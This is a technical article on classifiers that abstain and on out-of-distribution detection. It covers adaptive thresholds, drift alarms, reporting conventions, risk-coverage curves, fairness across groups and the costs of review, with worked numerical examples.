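2. For each candidate threshold, estimate the miss rate as the share of confirmed OOD inputs that score above it, and add a safety margin for sampling error.
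3. Once the estimate plus the margin is within the limit for some threshold, adopt the lowest such threshold.
4. From then on, send the expert every input that scores at or below the threshold, and a random fraction p of those above it.
5. Update the estimates after each input. As confirmed OOD inputs accumulate, the margin shrinks and the threshold can fall, which reduces the review work.

The random sample in step 4 is essential because without it the expert would see only OOD inputs that the system had already caught, and the estimated miss rate would be far too low. Each OOD input in the sample counts 1/p times because it stands for others that nobody reviewed. If the system catches 950 OOD inputs and accepts 50, a 20% sample (p = 0.2) finds about 10 of the accepted ones. Counting each five times gives about 50, so the estimated miss rate is about 50/1,000, or 5%. The operator can't observe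 the total number of OOD inputs in the formula's denominator either, but can estimate it with the same weighting.

Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that if the traffic's distribution doesn't change and the expert has confirmed a minimum number of OOD inputs, the miss rate stays within the limit at all later times with a chosen probability. The guarantee needs to cover all later times because the procedure checks the estimate after every input. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for only one check, so over thousands of checks the estimate would eventually look safe by chance.

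#### How much review the start-up phase needs

In a simulated stream of 100,000 inputs, Vishwakarma and colleagues drew familiarity scores from bell curves centred on 5.5 for ID inputs and −6 for OOD inputs, both with a standard deviation of 4. The limit on the miss rate was 5% and p was 0.2. A fixed threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs would miss about 11% of the OOD ones here. The adaptive threshold stayed within the limit, but only after a period in which the expert reviewed everything:

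| OOD share of traffic | Inputs reviewed before the first usable threshold | OOD inputs among them (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |

The procedure needed about 354 confirmed OOD inputs in every case, so the number of reviews needed at start-up is 354 divided by the OOD share. If 2% of inputs are OOD, that is 17,700 reviews. A service with 100,000 inputs a day would receive that many in about four hours, though its reviewers would need much longer to check them. A hospital that scans 200 patients a day would have to review every scan for about three months.

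The threshold is still too cautious at that point, so the system abstains on more familiar inputs than the 5% miss-rate limit requires. With a 2.5% OOD share, the miss rate took an average of 37,500 inputs to settle within 2.5 percentage points of the limit, and 93,000 to settle within one point.

The proven guarantee does not cover these workloads. Vishwakarma and colleagues considered the constants in their theorem too pessimistic, so for the experiments they chose smaller ones by simulating coin tosses. They also allowed a 20% chance of failure. With those settings and 1,000 candidate thresholds, using the proven margin would require roughly 17,000 confirmed OOD inputs instead of 354. If 2% of inputs are OOD, that means reviewing more than 800,000 inputs. The smaller constants worked in the simulations, but an operator who must demonstrate a guaranteed limit cannot use the smaller workload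 as evidence.

#### The continuing sample

Sampling accepted inputs also creates work after the start-up phase. In the N(4, 1) and N(0, 1) example, with 100,000 inputs a day and 2% of them OOD, the system abstains on about 2,800 inputs at a 5% miss rate. A 20% sample of the remaining 97,200 adds about 19,400 reviews, which the abstain rate doesn't include. That is about seven times the number of abstentions.

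A 1% sample would need only about 970 extra reviews a day, but each OOD input in it would count 100 times, which makes the estimate noisier. For a 5% miss rate, an operator using the formula for the margin would then need about five times as many confirmed OOD inputs for the same precision. I expect most operators to accept slower learning, since they can't review a fifth of everything indefinitely.

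Vishwakarma and colleagues also ran the procedure on CIFAR-10 photographs with several OOD scores, including nearest-neighbour distance. It kept the miss rate within 5%, while the fixed threshold and a version of the procedure without the safety margin both exceeded that limit. In these simulations the expert's answers came from the dataset, so they were never late or wrong. If real reviewers mistake some OOD inputs for familiar ones, the estimated miss rate can be too low and the threshold can fall too far.

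### When the traffic changes

A limit on the miss rate and a limit on the ID abstain rate fail under different changes. At a fixed threshold, the OOD miss rate depends only on the OOD scores, so it doesn't change when the ID inputs drift or the share of OOD inputs changes. Vishwakarma and colleagues tested this by moving the centre of the ID scores from 5.5 to 5, with OOD scores centred on −5. The miss rate didn't change, but the calculated ID abstain rate at a 5% miss rate rises from 16% to 20%, so reviewers have more ID inputs to check.

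A new OOD source changes the miss rate. Halfway through one CIFAR-10 stream, Vishwakarma and colleagues replaced an OOD mixture of digits, house numbers and textures with one of scenes and object photographs, which are harder to tell from CIFAR-10 images. Estimates that included all past OOD inputs adjusted slowly, so the researchers used only a sliding window of the most recent confirmed OOD inputs. They signalled a change when the estimated miss rate, minus the margin, exceeded the limit.

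Smaller windows reacted sooner, but their margins never shrank enough to bring the threshold close to its best value. After the system restarted, a window of 10,000 worked better in the simulation than one of 5,000. In a service with 2,000 OOD inputs a day, even the smaller window would span at least two and a half days.

When the system detects a change, the safest response is to discard the old data and return to full review. The miss rate drops to zero immediately, but the start-up workload begins again. Between the change and its detection, the system can exceed its limit. The theorem doesn't cover this period, because it assumes the traffic stays the same.

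### An alarm about the traffic and abstention on one input

Abstention depends on a single input and a drift alarm on a whole set of recent inputs, so either can occur without the other. Suppose the ID scores shift from N(4, 1) to N(3.7, 1). At a threshold of 2.36, the system still accepts 91% of them, and hardly any individual score looks strange. But the average of 400 scores has a standard error of only 0.05, so a drop of 0.3 is six standard errors and easy to detect. Conversely, a single tumour scan among 1,000 ordinary ones may have an extreme score but barely affects the average.

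Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored classifiers that screen prompts to language models. The monitor uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which raises an alarm when the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the most recent scores and a stored reference sample is too wide. As with typicality tests on batches, an alarm doesn't identify which inputs to withhold, and the change in traffic may be harmless.

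Leong then ran the monitor on 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm on a representative mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. The test used only one classifier, and Leong had first removed the prompts it scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative ones, so unfiltered traffic could behave differently. Still, the result shows that an alarm calibrated on uniform data can go off because harmless traffic is varied.

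Combining conformal p-values into an alarm carries a related risk. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values into one test, assumes they are independent. P-values from the same calibration set are not, because an unlucky set shifts them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues prove that for large samples, with three test inputs for every calibration input, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes 20.5%, and they give a correction.

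#### Does adapting after an alarm help?

Leong also tested a conformal layer that outputs a set of labels and abstains unless the set contains exactly one. Coverage here means the share of prompts whose true label is in the set, and the target was 90%. On paraphrased harmful prompts, coverage fell from 91% to 40% for a classifier based on the DeBERTa language model, and from 89% to 18% for Llama Guard.

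To recover, the layer gave more weight to calibration examples that resembled the new traffic. That raised the share to 79% for DeBERTa but only to 19% for Llama Guard. The weighting worked poorly for Llama Guard because a simple model could perfectly separate old prompts from new ones in its 4,096-number representation, so no old example looked relevant. On a different shift, to jailbreaks from public collections, compressing Llama Guard's representation to 32 numbers raised its share from 55.5% to 88.5%.

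Leong did not measure abstain rates, so we don't know how much these recoveries depended on abstaining more often. A set that contains both labels always includes the right one, and the layer abstains on it, so the layer could reach 100% coverage in Leong's sense by sending every prompt to a reviewer. For DeBERTa on the jailbreaks, reweighting raised coverage to 98.5%, above its level before the shift, possibly because the layer abstained much more often. The calibration examples were all harmless and the new prompts were all harmful, so the test changed both the wording and the correct label.

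#### Testing for a drop in accuracy

An operator usually wants to know whether the classifier has become less accurate, and a change in scores is only indirect evidence of that. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, test for a drop in accuracy without labels on the new data. They train a small model on labelled data from the original source to estimate, from signals such as confidence, how likely each of the classifier's predictions is to be correct. They then compare the average estimate on a batch of new inputs with the average on ordinary test data.

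The operator chooses the largest acceptable drop in accuracy, and the test assumes at the start that the real drop is larger. It returns "suitable" if the data contradict that assumption strongly enough and "inconclusive" otherwise. An inconclusive result can mean that accuracy has fallen too far or just that the batch is too small. Pouget and colleagues state that the filter does not accept or reject individual inputs. On satellite images of land use, it detected every drop in accuracy of more than three percentage points.

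The filter's weakness is that its estimates of correctness must stay accurate on the new data. If a batch contains tumour scans that the classifier confidently labels "Alzheimer's disease", the filter may count those labels as probably right. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure accurate estimates without assumptions about how the data have changed. They recommend regularly checking the estimates against true labels and widening the safety margin where the estimates are too optimistic.

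### When to recalibrate

The first step is to distinguish a change in traffic from an error in the original threshold. If the threshold was set on 1,000 calibration inputs, a steady ID abstain rate of 6% instead of the 5% target is within the normal range of error. But with 98,000 ID inputs a day, the rate varies randomly by only about 0.1 percentage points from one day to the next, so a move from 5% to 6% between one week and the next indicates a change in traffic.

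If the abstain rate changes or an alarm goes off, the operator should have experts label a random sample of recent inputs. If the inputs are familiar and the classifier still labels them correctly, as it might after a harmless change in scanner settings, a new threshold will restore the planned workload. If the classifier now makes more errors, lowering the threshold to shorten the queue would put those errors into the records. The system should keep abstaining until someone retrains the classifier or confirms that it works on the new inputs.

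Recalibrating on unlabelled traffic is especially risky. Suppose the OOD share rises from 2% to 20%, OOD scores follow N(0, 1), and the operator resets the threshold so that 95% of all recent inputs pass. The threshold falls from 2.36 to −0.67, and the OOD miss rate, the share of OOD inputs that the system labels, rises from 0.9% to 75%. The dashboard still looks normal because the abstain rate returns to its usual 5%.

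Using only accepted inputs causes the opposite problem. These inputs have already passed the old threshold, so a new threshold that accepts 95% of them makes the system abstain on 9.75% of familiar inputs after one round, and on more after each further round. A sound calibration set needs confirmed familiar inputs from both sides of the threshold, in the proportions they arrive in. At a 20% OOD share, an expert who labels a random 1,250 inputs will find about 1,000 familiar ones, enough to set the new ID abstain rate with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

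## Tests of complete systems: abstain rate and false-positive rate together

A threshold sets how many inputs a system abstains on. To learn whether abstaining improves the system, evaluators have to test the classifier and its abstain region together, and count both the errors that remain and the correct labels that the system withholds.

Take a classifier that receives 10,000 honest payments and labels 200 of them as fraud, a false-positive rate of 2%. An engineer adds an abstain region, which absorbs 150 of those errors along with 850 payments that the classifier would have labelled correctly. The system now gives 50 false positives and 8,950 correct labels, and abstains 1,000 times. Its classifier false-positive rate depends on what happens to those 1,000 in the calculation:

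| Treatment of the 1,000 abstentions | Calculation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negatives, but not errors | 50 ÷ 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Left out | 50 ÷ 9,000 | 0.56% |
| Positives | 1,050 ÷ 10,000 | 10.5% |

If the system blocks every payment it can't label, 1,050 honest customers can't pay, and the system's false-positive rate is 10.5%. If people review the abstentions and wrongly block 3% of the honest payments, they add 30 false positives, and the system's rate is 0.8%. If they wrongly blocked more than 15%, the system would produce more false positives than the classifier did on its own.

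The two low figures are almost the same, but only one of them would fall if the system abstained at random. Suppose it abstained on 1,000 randomly chosen honest payments. It would avoid about 20 of the 200 errors, so the rate over all negatives would fall from 2% to 1.8%, while the rate over decided negatives would stay at 2%. The rate over decided negatives falls only if the abstain region contains more than its share of the errors. The system abstains on 10% of honest payments whether the region is good or random, so the abstain rate can't distinguish the two.

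### What a full report contains

The simplest remedy is to publish the counts, with a column for abstentions. The table below extends the example with 1,000 fraudulent payments and 200 OOD payments from a newly launched payment app. All the figures are invented.

| Payments | Labelled fraud | Abstained | Labelled honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, honest | 50 | 1,000 | 8,950 | 10,000 |
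| Familiar, fraudulent | 760 | 200 | 40 | 1,000 |
| OOD, honest | 20 | 90 | 40 | 150 |
| OOD, fraudulent | 5 | 30 | 15 | 50 |
| All | 835 | 1,320 | 9,045 | 11,200 |

Readers can calculate any rate from these counts, under any convention. The system abstains on 11.8% of payments overall, but on 10% of familiar honest payments, 20% of familiar fraudulent payments and 60% of OOD payments.

It matters whether the abstained payments are honest or fraudulent. Suppose the classifier alone caught 900 of the 1,000 familiar frauds. With the abstain region, it decides 800 of them and catches 95% of those, or 760. If abstained payments go through by default, the system stops fewer frauds than it would with no abstain region, even though its false-positive rate is only 0.5%.

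So a full report should also say how many abstained cases the reviewers labelled correctly, how many they labelled incorrectly, and how many got a default action. It should give the false-positive rate both over all negatives and over only those the classifier decided, and say how the threshold was chosen. OOD inputs with no correct label, such as the tumour scan, need their own row. The figures for OOD inputs usually come from a test set, because operators can't tell which live inputs are OOD.

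### How medicine reports inconclusive results

Diagnostic tests have the same problem, because many can come back inconclusive. In *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013) gathered 22 systematic reviews covering 1,156 studies of test accuracy. Only 35% of the studies adequately reported whether they had any inconclusive results.

Shinkins and colleagues recommend a table with three rows instead of two. They illustrate it with CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer:

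| Scan result | Cancer absent | Cancer present |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 130 |
| Inconclusive | 101 | 10 |
| Negative | 497 | 8 |

If researchers exclude the 111 inconclusive scans, the test has one false positive among 498 people without cancer, a rate of 0.2%, and 99% of its positive results are correct. A hospital might use the scan to replace flexible cystoscopy, an examination of the bladder with a camera on a bendable tube. Patients with an inconclusive scan would then go on to a more invasive examination, just like patients with a positive one. Counting inconclusive scans as positives raises the false-positive rate to 17%, and only 58% of the patients counted as positive have cancer.

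Shinkins and colleagues conclude that no single way of handling inconclusive results is best, and that the analysis should follow how doctors will use the test. Reporting coverage as well (85% here) is better than nothing, but they warn that readers may look only at the statistics they already know.

In the table, an inconclusive scan is also some evidence against cancer. The scan was inconclusive for 17% of people without cancer and 7% of people with it. About 9% of the inconclusive group had cancer, compared with 20% of all patients. In the payments example, the system abstains more often on fraud, so an abstention there is some evidence of fraud.

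*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a stricter rule, "intention to diagnose", which counts every inconclusive result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and a false positive otherwise. For the urography data, this gives a false-positive rate of 17% and a detection rate of 88%. No default action could produce both figures, because calling every inconclusive scan positive would give the same false-positive rate but catch ten more cancers. The rule is still a sensible worst case when nobody has followed up the abstentions.

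Shinkins and colleagues also separate valid inconclusive results from failed tests. A laboratory can often repeat a test that failed because the sample was contaminated, but repeating a test with a valid result in the grey area will probably give another inconclusive result. Shinkins and colleagues would keep failed tests out of the table and report them separately with their causes. An operator could do the same with corrupted files, which need a new upload rather than a specialist's opinion. Sometimes the reference test is inconclusive too, and *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, describes a nine-cell table that covers this. A classifier's test set would need the extra column for inconclusive reference results if the radiologists who supply the true labels can't always agree on one.

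Leaving out inconclusive cases can also hide a weakness. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, examiners judged whether the same gun had fired two cartridges. They were worse at identifying matches from a Beretta model, whose cartridges were harder to compare. This difference appeared only when the researchers included inconclusive decisions in the calculation, because examiners had avoided mistakes on the hard cases by calling them inconclusive.

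### Risk–coverage curves

A table of counts describes a system at one threshold. To compare systems over all thresholds, researchers rank the test inputs from most to least confident and compute the selective risk, which is the error rate among the inputs the system labels, at each level of coverage. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under it, often written AURC, summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better.

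The area can favour the system that is worse for a particular operator. Suppose two systems each rank ten inputs and would get two wrong. System A's errors are in fifth and tenth place, and system B's are in seventh and eighth.

| | Area | Selective risk at 60% coverage | Selective risk at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.095 | 17% | 12.5% |
| System B | 0.082 | 0% | 25% |

System B has the better area, but an operator whose reviewers can handle only 20% of the inputs would get twice as many errors from it.

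The area gives the most weight to the highest-confidence inputs, because an error on one of them counts at every level of coverage. In this example, an error in first place adds 29 times as much to the area as an error in tenth place. Much of the area therefore reflects systems that abstain on most inputs, which few operators would run.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) also reports areas under only part of the curve, up to 10% or 50% coverage. These suit applications such as diagnosis, where a low error rate may matter more than high coverage. They don't help an operator who wants to abstain on at most a tenth of inputs, because that operator needs the part of the curve between 90% and 100% coverage.

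Another option is to divide the accepted errors by all inputs instead of by labelled inputs, as Narasimhan and colleagues' cost formula does. An error ranked first then adds only ten times as much as one ranked tenth, and systems A and B tie. This gives less weight to the extreme end of the curve, but any average over thresholds can still hide the risk at the one threshold in use.

A point on the curve also describes a deployed system only if the operator can hit that coverage exactly. Researchers usually draw the curve from the test set after the fact. Liang and colleagues note that their curves measure only the potential of a score, and they leave the choice of threshold to later work. In deployment, operators set the threshold using older data, and the coverage drifts from the level they chose.

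Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good curve either. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *AURORA*, give the example of a classifier that reports 50% confidence on every input and is right half the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the system can't use it to choose which inputs to abstain on.

### Hard inputs and OOD inputs in one test

Narasimhan and colleagues tested whether the combined rule, which adds a term for ambiguity to a term for unusualness, works with imperfect scores. They used a network trained on ImageNet photographs and a test set in which half the images were OOD. Their risk measure counts an accepted OOD image three times as much as a wrong label on a familiar image.

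They tried the combined rule with two OOD scores. The residual score measures how much of an image's representation lies outside the main directions in which familiar images vary. The other score is simply the size of the representation. SIRC, the older method that multiplies two scores, uses the residual score here. The figures are areas under the risk–coverage curve:

| OOD images | Confidence alone | SIRC | Combined rule, residual | Combined rule, size |
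|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.257 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Colorectal (tissue) | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| iNaturalist | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.219 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| OpenImages-O | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.215 | 0.222 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

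Because half the test set is OOD, even a perfect system has to accept OOD images once its coverage passes 50%, so its area would be about 0.115. Ranking the images at random would give at least 0.375. The combined rule with the residual score comes fairly close to the best possible result on faces, but does about as well as chance on ImageNet-O.

With the residual score, the combined rule had the lowest area on five of the eight sets but did worse than confidence alone on the other three. With the size score, it did worse than confidence alone on all eight. The rule is optimal when its inputs are correct, but Narasimhan and colleagues stress that its performance depends on how good the two scores are. A developer who adds a weak density term to a decent confidence score can make the system worse.

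They also tested the version that learns from unlabelled traffic, on a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. When the OOD images in both the traffic and the test were house numbers, the area was 0.221, compared with 0.307 for confidence alone. When the OOD images in the traffic were general photographs instead, the area rose to 0.315 and the method lost its advantage. But the same general photographs helped the system detect scenes, so the mismatch wasn't always harmful.

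Each of these areas averages over every possible abstain rate, so an operator can't use them to work out how many errors would remain at a 10% abstain rate. OOD inputs also make up a far larger share of the test set than the 2% in the running example.

### When familiar classes look different

A perfect OOD detector can still leave the classifier with many errors. Liang and colleagues divide errors into three types: those on familiar inputs, those on unknown classes, and those on known classes whose appearance has changed. They argue that an abstaining system should catch all three and accept any input it would label correctly. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) still describes changes in appearance as an underexplored problem for such systems.

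Liang and colleagues tested existing classifiers on mixtures of familiar and shifted data. For ImageNet, they used 50,000 familiar photographs, 19 sets of artificially corrupted copies, and 17,256 photographs of unknown classes. They also used wildlife-camera pictures from new locations and product reviews by new users.

For a classifier that labels 88.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, most confidence scores became unreliable at high thresholds on the mixture of familiar photographs and unknown classes. As the system abstained more, its selective risk fell at first, but near zero coverage it rose almost to the error rate of a system that never abstains. Many of the images with the highest scores were therefore ones the classifier got wrong. An operator who kept tightening the threshold in response to errors would eventually have made the remaining labels less reliable.

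Three scores avoided this: a nearest-neighbour distance and two versions of the margin. The simpler margin is the difference between the two largest logits. Liang and colleagues prefer it to softmax confidence partly because confidence depends on the scale of the logits. Consider two inputs in a problem with four classes:

| | Logits | Confidence | Confidence with logits × 4 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
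| Input P | 2, 1, −5, −5 | 73% | 98.2% | 1.0 |
| Input Q | 2, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 55% | 98.4% | 1.3 |

Multiplying the logits by four leaves both labels unchanged but reverses the order of the two confidences, so the system abstains first on P instead of Q. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, can therefore change which inputs go to reviewers. The margin ranks Q higher at any scale. If the softmax values were the true probabilities, Chow's rule would make them the right basis for abstaining, so the argument for using the margin depends on networks' probabilities being wrong.

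Images can change a lot in appearance even when the camera setup stays the same. Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024), in *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, trained classifiers on images from a camera in a Swiss lake and tested them on images from ten other days, taken by the same camera at the same station and depth. One network's accuracy fell from 92% on the ordinary test set to 77% on the other days. They attribute the drop mainly to changes in how each class looked, and less to changes in how common each class was. Their best combination of networks reached 83% on the other days.

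They did not test an abstain region, but the accuracy figures give a minimum abstain rate. A system that abstained only on its errors would have to abstain on 16% of the images to bring the error rate among labelled images back from 23% to 8%. A real detector would also abstain on many images that the classifier had right. Biologists use these labels to estimate how common each species is, so abstaining more often on some species than on others would distort the estimates unless somebody labelled the remaining images.

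### Android malware, month by month

Herzog and colleagues ran the most realistic of these tests. They trained malware detectors on one year of Android apps, then moved forward one month at a time. Each month, the system chose a fixed number of apps for experts to label and retrained on them. To simulate abstention, they used scores from earlier months to set a threshold meant to reject a planned number of apps, between 100 and 1,500 a month, and counted how many it actually rejected.

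The plan was 400 rejections a month, but one system rejected more than 1,500 apps in the third month. Herzog and colleagues point out that some variation is reasonable, because a month with stranger apps should have more abstentions. But every system received the same apps, so differences between systems come from their scores.

They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that the system flags. The table gives results for apps from 2019 to 2021, with 50 expert labels a month. The column for F1 with abstention shows the average over all the planned rejection levels. The area is scaled so that the worst system in the full comparison has 100.

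| System | F1, no abstention | F1, with abstention | Average gap between planned and actual rejections | Area under risk–coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network, reduced training set | 69% | 80% | 60% | 27 |
| CADE, softmax confidence | 62% | 73% | 87% | 72 |
| HCC, softmax confidence | 75% | 70% | 57% | 23 |
| Linear classifier, full training set | 63% | 57% | 43% | 26 |
| Linear classifier, reduced training set | 69% | 45% | 45% | 18 |

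CADE and HCC are more elaborate networks that learn to place similar apps close together. Abstaining helped the simple network and CADE but made the other three systems worse. In one month, rejecting apps lowered the linear classifier's performance by about 40%. Even the steadiest system missed its planned number of rejections by 43% on average.

The linear classifier with a reduced training set, in the last row of the table, has the best area but also the lowest F1 once it abstains. Herzog and colleagues explain that the area combines all errors, so it doesn't show how they are split between the two classes.

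An invented example shows how this can happen. A detector receives 900 harmless apps and 100 malicious ones. It flags 60 of the malicious apps and 20 of the harmless ones, for an error rate of 6% and an F1 of 67%. It then abstains on the 100 apps with the lowest confidence. These are 50 malicious apps it had flagged correctly, 10 it had missed, and 40 harmless apps, including all 20 false alarms. Among the remaining 900 apps, the error rate is 3.3% and the false-positive rate is zero. But the detector now flags only 10 of the 40 malicious apps it decides on, and F1 falls to 40%. The risk–coverage curve and the false-positive rate both improve, even though the detector is much less useful for finding malware.

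To catch such failures, Herzog and colleagues propose reporting the area along with F1 after abstention, the worst drop in any month, and the gap between planned and actual rejections. These are less convenient than one number, but they describe what an operator would experience.

### Who benefits from abstention

Errors can also fall unevenly across groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested confidence-based abstention on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In each dataset, classifiers tend to rely on a shortcut that works for most inputs but fails for a minority.

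One task was to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. The Stanford AI Lab's account of the work explains that such a classifier fails on patients who have fluid but no drain yet. These patients need the test most because they are still untreated.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more. For the group with the lowest accuracy at the start, the results were much worse:

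- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognize hair colour, this group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more.
- On the X-rays, on pictures of birds and on online comments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others, with little overall gain.
- On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when the system abstained on half of all inputs. The group with the next-lowest accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

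To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a signed margin, which equals the confidence if the predicted label is right and the negative of the confidence if it is wrong. This is different from the logit margin above. With a threshold τ, the system abstains on every input whose signed margin lies between −τ and τ. Accuracy on the remaining inputs depends on how much of the distribution of signed margins lies above τ and how much lies below −τ.

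Suppose the signed margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The majority, 90% of inputs, has a mean of 1, and the minority has a mean of −0.25. Setting τ to 1 has these effects:

| Group | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention | Share of inputs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Minority | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| Everyone | 80% | 91% | 50% |

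Abstaining removes the middle of each curve. Most of what remains is on the correct side for the majority but on the wrong side for the minority, because the shortcut makes the classifier confidently wrong on the minority. The minority is a tenth of the inputs, but its share of all errors rises from 30% to 52%. Overall accuracy rises by 11 points, so the change would look like a success in a report without a breakdown by group.

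Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, including this one, abstaining steadily raises a group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or more and steadily lowers it otherwise. The rule doesn't explain the results on the X-rays and birds, where the weakest group's signed margins had a long tail of confident errors and its accuracy started above 50%, rose, and then fell.

Abstention can also raise a group's accuracy while widening the gap between that group and others. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions at each threshold but spreads its abstentions without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the hypothetical ones on the groups with the lowest accuracy.

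They propose reducing the accuracy gap between groups before adding an abstain region. To do this, they trained classifiers with group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the highest group loss instead of the average loss. The groups then had similar accuracy and signed margins before any abstaining. Abstaining helped the weakest group on every dataset, at roughly the same rate as for the imaginary comparison classifier. Small gaps remained on the X-ray and bird datasets.

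The method needs a group label for every training example, and developers often lack these labels or don't know which groups matter. Abstain rates can also differ between groups even when accuracy is equal. In the example above, the system hands 67% of the minority's inputs and 48% of the majority's to a human reviewer, so minority patients would wait for review more often. Jones and colleagues leave the fairness of unequal coverage to later work. An operator who knows the groups in a test set can at least report accuracy and abstain rate for each.

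### Errors inside the abstain region

The payments example assumed that 150 of the 1,000 abstentions on honest payments would have been errors. An operator wouldn't normally know this. Finding out requires both the true answer and the label that the classifier withheld. Without both, the operator can't tell whether the 1,000 abstentions prevented 150 errors or none.

An operator who runs the classifier can record the withheld label and compare it with the reviewer's decision, but a customer who buys the classifier as a service may never receive that label. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) treat withheld predictions as missing data and try to estimate how accurate the classifier would have been if it had never abstained. This estimate matters when the withheld predictions are the fallback, for example if a radiologist can't decide either,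 or if a driver doesn't respond to a car's request for help.

The labels a system gives generally can't show how accurate it would be if it answered every input. Suppose a classifier answers 50 of 100 test inputs, gets them all right, and always abstains on the other 50. Its accuracy on all 100 could be anything from 50% to 100%. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range, because the system would keep abstaining on the same kinds of input.

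Choe and colleagues show that a classifier's accuracy on all inputs, including those it abstains on, can be estimated if the test data is independent of the training data and every input has at least a small chance of getting an answer. In their worked example, a classifier is always right on 50 easy inputs and right 80% of the time on 50 hard ones. It answers all the easy inputs and a random fifth of the hard ones, so an evaluator sees 58 correct labels out of 60, or 97%. To correct for the missing answers, the evaluator counts each of the ten answered hard inputs five times, so the 8 correct ones count as 40. The estimate for all 100 inputs is then (50 + 40) ÷ 100, or 90%.

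In practice, evaluators don't know how likely the classifier was to answer each input, so they have to estimate it. Choe and colleagues also fit a second model, which predicts how well the classifier does on each input, and use the weighted answers to correct that model's mistakes. In a simulation with 2,000 inputs, they used random forests for both models and computed 95% confidence intervals for the difference in accuracy between two classifiers. Their intervals missed the true difference 5% of the time, as they should. Intervals based on weighting alone missed it 14% of the time, and intervals based on the prediction model alone missed it 64% of the time.

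High accuracy on the withheld inputs means that the classifier is a good fallback, but also that many of its abstentions were unnecessary. Choe and colleagues compare their measure with an older one by Condessa and colleagues, which counts correct labels and abstentions that avoided an error. Suppose a second classifier is right on only 60% of the hard inputs and otherwise behaves like the one above. Its accuracy on all inputs is 80% instead of 90%, but it scores 72% on the older measure, while the first classifier scores 66%, because more of its abstentions were justified. Choe and colleagues' measure is better for a buyer choosing a fallback, and the older one is more useful to an engineer adjusting the abstain region.

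Most deployed systems abstain whenever a score crosses a fixed threshold, which breaks the condition that every input has some chance of an answer. Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors could require vendors to guarantee that chance. In live use, the system would then have to label some inputs on which it would otherwise abstain. If it answered 1% of the 1,000 honest payments in its abstain region, it would label about ten of them a day and get one or two wrong. Each of these errors would count as 100 in the estimate of hidden errors, so after one day the estimate of 150 would have a standard error of about 120. Averaging over 100 similar days would reduce the standard error to about 12. A hospital could avoid the risk to patients by running the audit on archived scans with known diagnoses, as long as the vendor had not trained on them.

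## Queueing models and cost simulations: what a high abstain rate costs

An operator who has estimated how many errors an abstain region prevents can weigh them against the cost of handling the abstentions. Chow's rule assumes a constant cost per abstention, but in a running system that cost has several parts, some of which grow with the abstain rate.

### The cost of one abstention

The most visible effect of an abstention is the time a reviewer spends on it. Abstaining also delays the decision, which hardly matters for a wildlife photograph but can matter a great deal for a brain scan. If a slower model processes the input before a person sees it, the operator pays for the extra computation. If the system takes a default action instead, such as blocking a payment, the user loses the service. Reviewers also make mistakes, so abstaining replaces the classifier's chance of error with the reviewer's.

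For a system that sends its abstentions to people, the average cost per input is

cost = m + (1 − r) × s × L + r × (c + d + h × L)

- m is the cost per input of running and monitoring the classifier.
- r is the abstain rate.
- s is the selective risk.
- L is the cost of a wrong label.
- c is the cost of a reviewer's time for one case, and d is the cost of the delay.
- h is the reviewers' error rate on the abstained inputs.

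A second model adds its computation to c. With a default refusal, the average loss from refusing takes the place of the last bracket.

### When abstaining pays for itself

Let e be the share of abstained inputs that the classifier would have labelled wrongly. Labelling those inputs would cost e × L each on average, so abstaining saves money only if

e > h + (c + d) / L

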